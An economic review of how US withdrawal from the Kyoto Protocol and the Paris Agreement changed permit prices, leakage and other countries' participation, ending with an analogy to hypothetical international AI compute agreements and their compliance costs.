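The rise from $40.7 to $65.9 in Löschel and Zhang's forecasts combines the effects of the United States leaving the treaty and the sellers no longer competing. Löschel and Zhang do not model a cartel with the United States still in the treaty. They pair the two changes because sellers facing a price of zero have a strong motive to hold back supply, but sellers could also have gained by doing so while the United States was buying.

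*Trading Hot Air*, by Klepper and Peterson, keeps the sellers' rules the same and changes only whether the United States takes part. It uses DART, a model of the world economy in which permit prices also affect energy prices and trade. In four variants, the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe act as one seller. This seller either sells hot air abroad while its own firms emit for free, or charges its firms the same price as foreigners, and it aims for either the highest permit revenue or the highest national welfare. In a fifth variant, firms receive all the permits and compete with one another.

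| How the sellers behave | Price with the US | Price without the US |
|---|---|---|
| Home firms emit for free, aim is welfare | $33 | $20 |
| Home firms emit for free, aim is revenue | $36 | $26 |
| Home firms pay too, aim is welfare | $22 | $8 |
| Home firms pay too, aim is revenue | $40 | $31 |
| Firms hold the permits and compete | $9 | 0 |

The price falls in all five variants. In the first, the seller responds to the American departure by putting 30% of its hot air on the market instead of 65%. The price still drops by 40%, because the United States would have accounted for about 60% of demand. The departure also leaves slightly more hot air to sell, because American emission cuts would have caused leakage to countries such as Russia, using up part of their surplus.

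This makes it unlikely that the American absence alone would have raised the other countries' costs. That could happen only if the departure led sellers to form a cartel they would not otherwise have formed.

Even if the sellers had formed a new cartel, the permit price might have stayed below its level with the United States in. *The evolution of a climate regime* (Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues, 2002) estimates a price of just under $50 with the United States in and the original targets, and under $5 without the United States and with the later, looser targets. If Russia and Ukraine then form a cartel, the price rises to about $25. On these figures, the remaining buyers are better off without the United States whether or not the sellers form a cartel. The results may differ from Löschel and Zhang's partly because their study models only carbon dioxide, while Babiker and colleagues include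 all six gases in the treaty, some of which are cheap to cut. With more cheap alternatives, buyers depend less on the sellers.

The cartel would have been hard to hold together. Babiker and colleagues doubted that Eastern European countries would take part, since they wanted to join the European Union. These countries would also have had little need to take part. By selling freely at the price that Russia and Ukraine kept up, they would have earned $2.9 billion a year, against $3.0 billion for the two countries restricting their sales. This is the free-rider problem that d'Aspremont and colleagues described for cartels. Governments must also control the sales, because if they hand the permits to thousands of firms, nobody can restrict the supply.

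Other studies find an effect in the same direction but differ on its size. Böhringer and Löschel (2003), in *Market Power and Hot Air in International Emissions Trading*, find that the American withdrawal sharply reduces the treaty's effect on emissions, permit sellers' revenue and compliance costs in the remaining OECD countries. *Policy analysis of the effects of the Kyoto Protocol* (2007), from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, gives their figures for a case in which the United States is out and no hot air is used. The permit price is $13 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or about $48 per tonne of carbon. Compliance costs 0.05% of GDP for the European Union and Japan and 0.1% for Canada, while Russia and its neighbours gain 0.4%.

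*Estimates of the Costs of Kyoto Marrakesh versus the McKibbin Wilcoxen Blueprint* cites studies in which US withdrawal, together with looser targets, reduces permit prices by 14% to 85%. Because this range is so wide, the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

### Looser targets after the United States left

The remaining members also renegotiated their obligations. Talks in The Hague had collapsed in November 2000 in a dispute between the European Union and a group including the United States, Japan, Canada and Russia. The European Union wanted strict limits on how many permits a country could buy instead of cutting emissions at home, and on how much credit it could claim for "sinks", the forests and farmland that absorb carbon.

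After the United States pulled out in March 2001, the European Union conceded both points at meetings in Bonn that July and Marrakech that November. According to Babiker and colleagues, the departure made the others more determined to reach an agreement and made concessions easier, because negotiators had opposed some of these provisions when they thought the United States would benefit most. Russia, whose ratification was now needed, secured an increase in its allowance for managed forests from 17.6 to 33 MtC a year.

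Löschel and Zhang calculate that these credits reduced the average cut from 5.2% to 1.9% of 1990 emissions, counting the United States as if it had stayed. For the countries that remained, the average fell from 4.3% to 0.9%. Japan's target went from a 6% cut to a 1.1% cut. Canada, which had also promised a 6% cut, could now emit 5.2% more than in 1990.

Lower permit prices after 2001 could therefore come from the American departure or from the looser targets. Löschel and Zhang's figures make it possible to separate the two effects roughly. The table gives the total real cut the parties would have had to make in 2010 and the competitive price implied by the cost curves. The two prices for the original targets are new calculations from those curves.

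| | Original targets | Looser targets |
|---|---|---|
| US in | 590 MtC, about $58 | 460 MtC, about $41 |
| US out | 32 MtC, about $2 | none (surplus of 54 MtC), 0 |

The US departure accounts for nearly all of the fall in the price. With the original targets, it would have lowered the price from about $58 to about $2. The looser targets then removed the last 32 MtC of required cuts and created a surplus. Those targets were partly a result of the departure, so a party that stays out can lower the others' compliance costs through the negotiations as well as through the market.

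The price of exactly zero in the table is uncertain because it depends on the hot air exceeding 298 MtC. Estimates from most models range from 111 to 374 MtC, because nobody knew how fast the Russian and Ukrainian economies would recover. Babiker and colleagues assumed 230 MtC and got a very low but positive price. The amount matters much less in the cartel case, since the sellers would offer only 126 MtC. For the published version of their article, Löschel and Zhang also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, and it supported their main results.

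### Permits for later and research for later

Kyoto let countries keep unused permits for later periods, which economists call banking. A seller that expects permits to be valuable after 2012 will not sell them cheaply in 2010, even without a cartel. Manne and Richels (2001), in *US Rejection of the Kyoto Protocol*, therefore expected the remaining OECD countries' costs to fall by less than other studies suggested. Klepper and Peterson report that, in this model, it is profitable for sellers to bank over 80% of their hot air if the United States takes part and over 90% if it does not.

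Klepper and Peterson thought this assumed too much foresight from sellers. When they wrote, no country had agreed to any limits beyond 2012, and they doubted that governments would plan permit sales more than a decade ahead. The argument for banking also depends on whether sellers expect the absent country to return. Löschel and Zhang list an American return to the treaty among the reasons to expect higher prices later, so a departure that looks temporary should lower the price by less than one that looks permanent.

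Banking permits for later use makes a treaty look more effective than it is over the long run. If Russia keeps a permit in 2010 instead of selling it, a would-be buyer has to cut a tonne that year, but whoever uses the permit later can emit that tonne then.

The permit price also affects research. Buchner, Carraro and Cersosimo model this effect in *On the Consequences of the US Withdrawal from the Kyoto-Bonn Protocol*. In their model, the price falls when the United States leaves, which reduces the reward for inventing ways to save energy. With less research, the remaining countries emit more and need more permits, which pushes the price part of the way back up. They therefore predict a smaller fall than most studies that treat technology as fixed. Signatories would also enter any later period with less of the technology needed for deeper cuts.

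The forecasts assume that members do only what the protocol required, but some planned to do more. Babiker and colleagues note that Sweden and Britain had adopted tougher domestic targets, that the Netherlands had limited its use of foreign permits, and that the European Commission's proposed trading scheme would restrict which foreign credits companies could use. Countries that take such steps pay more than the models predict. If only a few do so, they also leave more hot air for other members, whose costs fall as a result, and total emissions fall by less than the extra cuts.

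### Permit prices from 2008 to 2012

Actual prices are a poor test of these forecasts because the models represent a single market with a single price. In practice, governments sold surplus permits to one another privately, often at confidential prices. Companies in the European Union traded mainly in the Union's own scheme, which covered large industrial and energy plants. The price there depended mostly on how strict the scheme's own cap was, so a high price would not show that Kyoto's permits were scarce.

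Credits under the Kyoto system still had a substantial price in 2008 but were nearly worthless by the end of 2012. The low price fits the forecasts of a glut, but other factors would probably have caused a glut anyway. The financial crisis cut industrial emissions in every buying region, and projects in developing countries produced large numbers of credits. Löschel and Zhang had left these credits out of their calculations, as had Klepper and Peterson. Babiker and colleagues had pointed out in 2002 that if growth were only slightly slower than they assumed, the remaining members would come in under their combined limit without doing anything. The recession slowed growth far more than that, so the fall in prices cannot be used to measure how much the absence of the United States saved the members.

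## Did other countries lose, or leave, when the United States left the climate treaties?

Without the American emissions cuts, the remaining countries mostly lose climate protection if they keep to their own targets. They can keep that protection by making up the shortfall themselves, but then they pay more.

Few countries followed the United States out. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol about ten years after President Bush rejected it, and Japan and Russia refused new targets. No other country had left the Paris Agreement by January 2026, when the second American exit took effect.

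### Leakage through trade and through fuel prices

When a country stays out, the others lose the emissions cuts it would have made. Leakage can also undo part of their own cuts, in two ways.

Emissions cuts by treaty members can raise emissions in other countries through trade and fuel prices. Trade lets production move to countries without a carbon tax. When members burn less oil, gas and coal, world prices fall and outsiders burn more, even if no factory moves.

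Little cheap fuel leaks to outsiders in this way if producers cut output sharply when prices fall. If they keep producing, the outsiders buy the fuel that members no longer want.

### The Paris Agreement with one country missing

*The consequences of non-participation in the Paris Agreement* (Larch and Wanner, 2024) estimates that the agreement would lose 38.2% of its emission cut without the United States and 24.1% without China. An earlier working paper, *The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement* (Larch and Wanner, 2022), explains the method in detail.

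The study uses a gravity model, a standard tool in trade economics in which two countries trade more with each other if their economies are large and barriers such as distance and language are low. The model covers 140 countries and country groups with data for 2014. It also includes a world fuel market in which a 1% fall in the real price reduces supply by about 2%.

Countries wrote their Paris pledges in different forms, so Larch and Wanner convert each one into a percentage cut below the emissions projected for 2030 without new policies. The American pledge becomes a cut of 47%, the Japanese 41% and the Chinese 11.3%. India's becomes zero, because it allowed at least as much as India was projected to emit. Together, the pledges amount to a 25.4% cut in world emissions.

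The model then runs 140 times. In each run, one country drops out and has no carbon tax, while every other country sets its tax just high enough to meet its target.

In the American case, the direct loss is 47% of the 5,156 million tonnes of carbon dioxide the United States emitted in the base year. That is about 2,420 million tonnes, or 31.8% of the world cut. In the model, fuel becomes cheaper as the other countries cut back, and American emissions rise by 9.5%, or about 490 million tonnes. This leakage offsets 9.4% of the other countries' cuts and equals 6.4% of the original world cut.

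| Who drops out | Direct loss | Loss through leakage | Total share of world cut lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.8% | 6.4% | 38.2% |
| China | 11.9% | 12.2% | 24.1% |
| European Union | 18.5% | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| Japan | 5.6% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| India | 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

China's pledge was mild, so losing it would matter less than losing the American one. But without a pledge, China would burn so much of the fuel made cheaper by other countries' cuts that this leakage would double the loss. India's pledge required nothing beyond current trends, yet its departure would still shrink the worldwide emissions cut by 4%.

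Almost all of this leakage comes through fuel prices. Of the 9.5% rise in American emissions, Larch and Wanner attribute 8.2 points to firms using more fossil fuel to make the same goods and only 0.5 to a shift towards energy-intensive industries. They suggest that treaties might limit the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand for them.

The leakage estimates depend on an assumption about how strongly fuel producers react to prices, which Larch and Wanner took from earlier research. When they vary this assumption, the loss without the United States ranges from 34.6% to 43.6%, and the loss without China from 17.2% to 33.7%. Their model also produces more leakage than most. In a test where only the industrial countries cut emissions, by 20%, the leakage rate was 25.6%, while a comparison of other models had found 5% to 19%. Part of the gap exists because the industrial countries' share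 of world emissions had shrunk by 2014.

The calculation of the direct loss is more certain, but it assumes that the United States would have kept its whole pledge inside the agreement and would make no cuts outside it. *Effects of the US withdrawal from Paris Agreement* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2018) cites a projection that cheap natural gas could cut American emissions by about 26% by 2030 even without the Clean Power Plan, the main federal rule for power stations. If so, the direct loss is smaller than Larch and Wanner calculate.

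### What members gain and lose if they keep their own targets

Larch and Wanner also compare countries' welfare, counting climate damage as well as income. They find that the overwhelming majority of countries gain from the Paris Agreement and that most would gain very little by staying out alone.

The gain from leaving is smaller than the theory of free riding would suggest, but it may still be above zero, so the agreement is not necessarily stable. A modest loss of reputation or trade could outweigh a gain that small.

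The remaining members clearly lose some climate protection when the United States leaves. *How bad could Trump's Paris Agreement withdrawal be?* (Kopp, 2017) estimates that a missed American pledge would do about $100 billion of damage to the world economy. The effect on the remaining members' costs is less obvious. In Larch and Wanner's model, a country's carbon tax raises the price of fuel just enough to keep fuel use within the country's target. To use invented numbers, if fuel must cost 150 to meet the target and the world price is 90, the tax must be 60. If the United States leaves and burns more fuel, the world price might rise to 100, and the tax would then need to be only 50.

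The carbon price has fallen, but users still pay 150, and 10 of that now goes to fuel producers instead of the country's treasury. This makes fuel importers worse off and fuel exporters better off. A lower carbon price is therefore poor evidence that the treaty has become cheaper for a member, unless the member was buying permits from abroad, as under Kyoto.

Fuel exporters may have other reasons to welcome an American exit. Bourany and Rosenthal-Kay (2025), in *The Winners and Losers of Climate Policies*, calculate that worldwide cooperation on carbon taxes would cost fossil fuel producers and coal-reliant countries more than climate change does. This is compatible with Larch and Wanner's result, since a large majority of countries can gain while a minority loses heavily. A weaker agreement harms that minority less.

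Estimates of the gain from staying out also depend on which benefits economists count. Brookings' *Global economic and environmental outcomes of the Paris Agreement* summarises a study by Weifeng Liu and colleagues, who remove the United States, China and Australia from the agreement one at a time. Each country has a higher GDP outside the agreement, but is worse off once Liu and colleagues also count a safer climate and the domestic benefits of burning less fuel, such as cleaner air.

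Perdana and Tyers (2018), in *Global Climate Change Mitigation*, are less optimistic. They divide the world into eight regions, each of which either adopts a carbon tax of $20 a tonne or does nothing, and add up the costs and climate benefits over about 50 years. The United States and China emit so much that each would gain by adopting the tax even if no other region did. Every other region does best by free riding, whatever the rest do. Australia is among them, although Liu and colleagues find that it would lose by leaving. Part of the difference could be that Perdana and Tyers base the benefits on a safer climate and leave out the cleaner air that a country gets from its own cuts.

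Perdana and Tyers find that even the regions that gain in the long run are worse off for at least two decades, so a government that looks only a few elections ahead would see a loss.

### What members pay if they fill the gap

The figures so far are based on each member doing exactly what it promised. Other researchers instead hold total world emissions constant, so other countries must cut an extra tonne for every tonne the United States adds.

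*The Impacts of U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (Dai, Zhang and Wang, 2017) takes this approach for China, the European Union and Japan. The United States had pledged to cut emissions to about 27% below their 2005 level by 2025. The paper considers cases where it cuts them by only 20%, by only half of what it pledged, or not at all. The other countries share the extra cuts in proportion to their populations. A poster on the same research, *The impacts of US' withdrawal from Paris Agreement on carbon emission space* (Dai, Zhang and Wang, 2017), gives results for two limits on world emissions, the total implied by the Paris pledges and the tighter total needed to keep warming below 2°C.

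The table shows how much higher costs (in 2002 dollars) would be in 2030 than if the United States kept its promise. The lower figure in each range is for the smallest American shortfall, and the higher figure is for no American emissions cut.

| | China | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price per tonne, pledges total | +$1.1 to $4.6 | +$3.6 to $14.9 | +$1.8 to $7.6 |
| Loss of GDP, pledges total | +$4.8bn to $19.8bn | +$3.1bn to $13.2bn | +$0.5bn to $2.3bn |
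| Carbon price per tonne, 2°C limit | +$4.4 to $14.6 | +$9.7 to $35.4 | +$16.0 to $53.5 |
| Loss of GDP, 2°C limit | +$22.0bn to $71.1bn | +$9.4bn to $32.1bn | +$4.1bn to $13.5bn |

Every figure is a loss. Japan's total loss is the smallest, but its loss per person under the 2°C limit is the largest, at up to about $112 a year, compared with $71 in the European Union and $53 in China.

Dai and colleagues (2018) estimated the losses if the United States made no cut and other countries made up the difference, so that the world still met the total pledged. Keeping its pledge would cost the United States $103 billion of GDP in 2030, and making no cut would save it $93 billion of that. China's loss would rise from $127 billion to $146 billion, and India's from $4.3 billion to $7.4 billion. Cutting one more tonne of emissions costs $136 in the United States, $23 in China and $3.50 in India, so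 the cuts would move to where they are cheaper. Permit trading would also move them there, but the United States would have to pay for them.

A longer-run study, *The global impacts of US climate policy*, estimates that meeting the 2°C goal without the United States would raise the world's total cost of cutting emissions by 18% between 2015 and 2100. Poorer countries would have to do much of the extra cutting. Over 85 years, the remaining countries would probably use up the cheap cuts and have to turn to expensive ones.

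These estimates assume that the other countries fill the gap. That is a strong assumption, because the Paris Agreement sets a common temperature goal but doesn't require any member to make up for another's failure. Dai and colleagues also divided the work by population, one of several possible ways to share it. This gives China and India the largest shares, while a rule based on income would give Europe and Japan more. Their model makes little use of low-carbon technologies, which tends to raise the estimated costs.

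The results of these studies therefore differ from the Kyoto forecasts, in which the permit price usually fell, mostly because the members hold different things fixed.

| What the remaining members keep | Their own cuts | Their compliance cost | The risk reduction they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| National targets, each met at home | Same | Little changed, apart from fuel and trade | Smaller |
| National targets, with permit trading | Smaller | Usually lower for buyers | Smaller |
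| A world limit | Larger | Higher | Same |

### Leakage under Kyoto, measured afterwards

Economists have also looked for leakage in what countries did under Kyoto, which set binding targets only for industrial countries and lost the largest of them, the United States. Larch and Wanner cite two studies by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr as evidence that this partial coverage severely harmed the treaty.

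In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Aichele and Felbermayr estimate that a Kyoto target reduced a country's own emissions by about 7%. The target left the country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from everything its people consume, including imports, unchanged because the country imported more carbon-intensive goods. Because countries that accept targets may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions, they use membership of the International Criminal Court as an indicator of a country's general readiness to join treaties. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), they find that targets raised the carbon contained in imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

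Aichele and Felbermayr find much more leakage through trade than Larch and Wanner do. One likely reason is that Kyoto left most of the developing world without targets, including China, while Larch and Wanner leave out only one country at a time. The 8% is not an estimate of the effect of the American absence, because China and India would have had no targets even if the United States had ratified. China also joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and its exports boomed afterward, which makes the effect of the treaty harder to isolate.

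### Who ratified Kyoto after the United States refused

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrial countries that produced at least 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced about 36% of those emissions, so without it, nearly all the other large industrial emitters had to ratify.

With the United States out, the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russia, and without Japan it would have needed almost every other industrial country. This made Russia pivotal, in game-theory terms, and Japan nearly so, and both used their position to get looser targets at Bonn and Marrakech in 2001. Australia refused to ratify in 2002, but the European Union, Japan and Canada ratified that year. Russia waited until November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry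 into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

The American refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol delayed the treaty and let Russia demand more in return for joining, but it did not set off a widespread withdrawal. Australia joined in 2007 after a change of government, even though the United States was still outside.

### Canada leaves, and Japan and Russia refuse new targets

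Some countries pulled back later, when the first targets were about to expire. Japan announced in 2010 that it would not accept a target for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and Russia took the same position. Both remained parties to the protocol. New Zealand also declined a second target and made a voluntary pledge outside the protocol instead.

Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended. Its emissions were far above its limit, and its environment minister said that staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign permits. By leaving in time, Canada avoided accounting for the excess.

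All these governments complained that the treaty did not cover the largest emitters. Canada tied its policy most closely to that of the United States. In 2010 it had adopted the same voluntary target, a 17% cut from 2005 levels by 2020, and said it would adjust the target to match whatever the United States enacted. Most of Canada's trade is with the United States, so a stricter Canadian policy would have put its firms at a disadvantage against their main competitors.

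But China, the other large emitter without a target, emitted more than the United States by 2010, and an American return would not have resolved Japan's objection that China had no limit. Canada also had a growing oil industry and, from 2006, a government that disliked the treaty. Canada left nearly ten years after the American refusal, so the refusal alone is unlikely to have caused the exit, though it probably made the exit easier to justify.

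The countries that accepted second-period targets were mostly European. The amendment that set those targets did not take legal effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered, because too few parties had ratified it earlier. The protocol still had more than 190 parties, but most of them had no target.

### The Paris Agreement after 2017 and 2025

After President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the other G20 members called the agreement irreversible. Nicaragua and Syria joined within months, and Russia did so in 2019. Kato and Itakura observe in *Analysis on Indirect Influences of the U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* that the announcement did not change the major emitters' positions.

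Turkey is the clearest exception. President Erdoğan said in July 2017 that the American decision made the Turkish parliament less likely to ratify the Paris Agreement. Parliament ratified it in October 2021, several months after the United States had returned. But Turkey had also been asking for access to climate finance for years, and it secured a package of loans at about the time it ratified, so the American decision was only part of the explanation for the delay.

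Some countries strengthened their pledges, but Brazil weakened its. In 2020, the European Union raised its target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 40% to 55% below 1990 levels, and China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. That year Brazil kept the same percentage cut in its pledge but raised its estimate of past emissions, which allowed it to emit more. President Bolsonaro had talked of leaving the agreement, and he was hostile to climate policy for domestic reasons.

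The American withdrawal also reduced funding for poorer countries. The United States had promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps these countries, and had paid $1 billion when Trump stopped the payments in 2017. Many of them had made part of their pledges conditional on such help. Larch and Wanner leave out these conditional pledges, so their estimate misses any emissions cuts that were lost with the funding.

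After Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, an Indonesian climate envoy asked publicly why his country should comply if the United States would not. Argentina's government considered leaving too. Neither country had left by January 2026. More than nine in ten members missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, but it fell only three weeks after Trump's order, so most would have missed it anyway. China announced later that year that it would cut emissions 7% to 10% below their peak by 2035, its first promise of an absolute cut.

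Some observers expected the countries that stayed to benefit. Clean Air Task Force (2025), a campaign group, argued that the American withdrawal would leave gaps in diplomacy, finance and clean technology that China was most likely to fill. A country that sells solar panels and batteries has a commercial reason to remain in a climate agreement even if others leave.

### Why so few exits

A government gains very little by leaving Paris. Members choose their own targets, and the agreement sets no penalty for missing them, so a government that wants to do less can submit a weak pledge or ignore the one it has. In Larch and Wanner's data, 34 of the 140 countries and country groups have a target of zero, some because they promised particular measures rather than a cut in emissions. Canada, by contrast, had a legal limit under Kyoto and would soon have had to pay for exceeding it. The lack of exits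 from Paris is therefore weak evidence that the members kept up their efforts.

Perdana and Tyers's results suggest another reason other countries might stay. If free riding is a country's best choice whatever the others do, American membership doesn't affect that choice. If such a country joined anyway, it did so for some other reason, and an American exit gives it no new reason to leave. Fuel prices may even discourage a second departure. Larch and Wanner find that a country that leaves benefits less from cheap fuel when the remaining members cut emissions less, and an American exit reduces those cuts considerably.

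Public support for the Paris agreement seems to depend only weakly on other countries' behaviour. In survey experiments in the United States and China, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that other countries' failure to keep their promises was unlikely to turn people against the agreement (*Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*, 2019). Governments may react more strongly than voters, particularly where their industries compete with American firms.

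*How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (Håkon Sælen and colleagues, 2020) models governments that adjust their pledges and their compliance in response to one another. In the model, the effect of an American exit depends mainly on how far other countries reciprocate. If they do, most of the extra emissions come from the United States at first, but eventually more come from other countries, because each round of pledges responds to the one before.

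The first American exit was too short to test this prediction. The United States was formally outside the Paris Agreement for only 107 days, from November 2020 to February 2021, and members renew their pledges every five years. Other governments had known since 2017 that it intended to leave, but they could expect a new president to bring it back.

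## Would a leader's absence make an AI agreement cheaper or dearer to keep?

When the United States left Kyoto, most forecasts of the remaining members' costs fell, because members could buy permits from one another and the biggest expected buyer had gone. No AI agreement lets its members trade permits, so they can't save money this way today. Most other effects of a leader's absence either raise members' costs or could move them in either direction, and researchers have measured few of these effects.

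### When a market in compute permits would bring the saving back

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agreement limits each member's training compute and lets members trade permits, each worth one unit of compute. A leader must give up 50 units it had planned to use, and a smaller country, the buyer, must give up 30. A third country, the seller, has a limit equal to its planned use, but it can use less and sell its spare permits. The first unit costs almost nothing to give up. Each further unit costs $1 million more than the last for the leader and the buyer, and $0.5 million more for the seller. Members trade until giving up one more unit would cost each of them the same.

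| | Permit price | Buyer's cost | Seller's net gain | Compute given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in | $20m | $400m | $400m | 80 units |
| Leader out | $10m | $250m | $100m | 30 units |
| Leader out, members make up its share | $26.7m | $1,111m | $44m | 80 units |
| Leader out, compute worth twice as much to members | $20m | $500m | $200m | 30 units |

When the leader takes part, the buyer gives up 20 units at a cost of $200 million and spends another $200 million on ten permits. Without the leader, the permit price halves and the buyer's total cost falls from $400 million to $250 million. The seller loses twice as much as the buyer saves, so their combined position is worse.

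The saving depends on members being able to trade permits. Without trade, the buyer would have to give up all 30 units itself, at a cost of $450 million, whether or not the leader had joined. Most AI proposals set a limit for each model or developer and don't include permits that can be sold.

Even with trade, the saving could disappear. If the two countries split the leader's 50 units equally to keep the world total the same, the buyer's bill rises to $1.1 billion. Rivalry could also cancel it. While the leader keeps training, a developer short of compute falls further behind, so each unit may be worth more to it. If that doubled the cost of giving up a unit, the buyer would pay $500 million, more than with the leader in. (The value of a unit could also fall, if the leader were so far ahead that it won the customers anyway.)

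For its departure to lower the permit price, the leader must also be a buyer. If its limit had equalled its planned use, it would have sold permits, and its departure would have raised the price from $7.5 million to $10 million. Whether a leader buys or sells depends on how the agreement hands out permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two ways of giving them away free, both taken from carbon markets. Grandfathering gives each company a fixed fraction of its past use, so a fast-growing leader would soon run short and have to buy. Benchmarking gives permits in proportion to a company's output, at a standard level of efficiency, so a leader more efficient than the standard would have spare permits it could sell.

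No such market exists. Bornstein and Bedi propose one to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and treat catastrophic risk as a side issue. Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is closer to a safety treaty. Under it, countries cap their production of robots and computing hardware, and companies bid for permits that they can trade freely, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, reports that the cap lets production grow fourfold a year. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the scenario's writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

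Kyoto's result would recur only if countries let companies trade permits across borders. If companies could trade only within their own country's cap, the leader's departure would not change the permit price elsewhere. Members would also need to know who uses how much compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists tools they could use to find out, including an international register of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud providers and ways to monitor workloads without exposing their contents.

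### What testing and paperwork cost

Most published estimates of compliance cost cover only spending on tests and paperwork, not what a developer forgoes by building less or releasing later.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what the developer of a general-purpose model would spend to comply with a draft of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The analysis uses the European Parliament's version, the strictest then under negotiation. The euro costs below add up its separate figures for internal tests, external tests and documentation.

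| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, the estimate assumes five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. It excludes safety work that developers already did. The Future Society, which was campaigning for stricter rules, calls its method "back-of-the-envelope". The estimate also predates the final Act and the code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

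The largest model takes 33 times as much investment as the smallest, but its compliance cost is less than twice as high. The same duties therefore take a larger share of investment from smaller developers, which are the ones left in an agreement when the leader stays out, though even for them that share is little more than 1%.

A much higher figure, 17%, comes from a study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two partners. A lobby group applied it to all spending on AI and concluded that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the figure covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that grades students, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Even for these systems, the full 17% applies only to companies that previously met none of the requirements. A company with no quality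 management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to run it. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still gives "up to 17%" as an estimate of the Act's cost, without these limits.

Under a proposed US rule, developers of advanced models would report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Trade groups called the estimate far too low, and one technology executive suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Rinehart also cites a government review that found one such official estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

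Even the executive's figure is small next to the cost of a frontier model, but waiting could cost far more. Suppose a testing rule delays the release of The Future Society's €1,993 million model by three months. If the developer's cost of capital is 10% a year, the delay would cost it about €50 million, 35 times the estimate for tests and documents. The developer would bear this cost whether or not the leader joins. But if the leader doesn't wait, the developer may also lose customers to it during those three months.

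### Chips, power and researchers

If members buy fewer chips, a developer that stays out may get them sooner or pay less, much as outsiders get cheaper fuel in the climate models. A leader's absence may also leave fewer chips for members, since the leader might have bought fewer if it had joined.

The number of chips that members free depends on who the members are. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. A purely European agreement could therefore free few chips. A limit on training alone might free even fewer, because members could use their chips to serve customers instead. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer prompts, about as much as they expect the largest training runs will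 soon need.

Electricity is harder to ship overseas than oil or coal. If a French data centre closes, an American one gets no extra power, though a developer can build its next data centre in France. The Carnegie Endowment reports that limits on grid capacity and building permits are tightening in the United States, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. Restraint by members with spare power would help a country outside the agreement most if those members still let its companies build data centres on their territory.

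Researchers can move more easily than power stations, and some may leave a laboratory that has agreed to slow down. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which people play governments and AI companies. Players in every role tried to gather researchers, compute and data, which is some evidence that participants in a race compete for staff. It is weak evidence about real salaries, because the players were not spending their own money.

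### Customers and investment

A carbon tax applies where a factory stands, so a company can avoid it by producing elsewhere, but many AI rules apply where people use the product. The AI Act covers any company whose systems or outputs are used in the EU, as AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026) explains. An American developer therefore faces the same duties in Europe as a French one, and gains little there from its government staying out of an agreement. By contrast, if France accepted a limit on training and the United States didn't, the American developer could train a stronger model at home and sell it in both countries.

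Critics of AI rules say the losses are already visible. McBride and Thierer (2025) write in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that European regulation has led numerous companies to withhold models from European consumers. They also expect rivals to use any American restraint to catch up with or overtake the United States.

The best data on withheld products give only partial support. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* collects cases in which companies launched AI products late or not at all. It finds greater regulatory barriers in the EU than in the UK, although their data protection laws are similar, and suggests that stricter enforcement and slower official guidance explain the difference. It finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays, and in nine cases the main cause appears unrelated to regulation. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect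 only in August 2025 and could not be enforced during the period studied, so they may still cause delays.

When a foreign company delays a launch in Europe, European users go without the product, but European developers face less competition. The number of delayed launches therefore doesn't measure how much members of an agreement lose to a developer that stays out.

There is less evidence on investment. NetChoice, an American technology lobby, argues that an audit law in Illinois burdens developers there with costs that competitors elsewhere avoid, and that investors will notice. The audits don't begin until 2028, so this is a prediction. Electricity, permits and capital also influence where companies build, so the effect of safety rules will be hard to isolate.

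### Paying for inspectors

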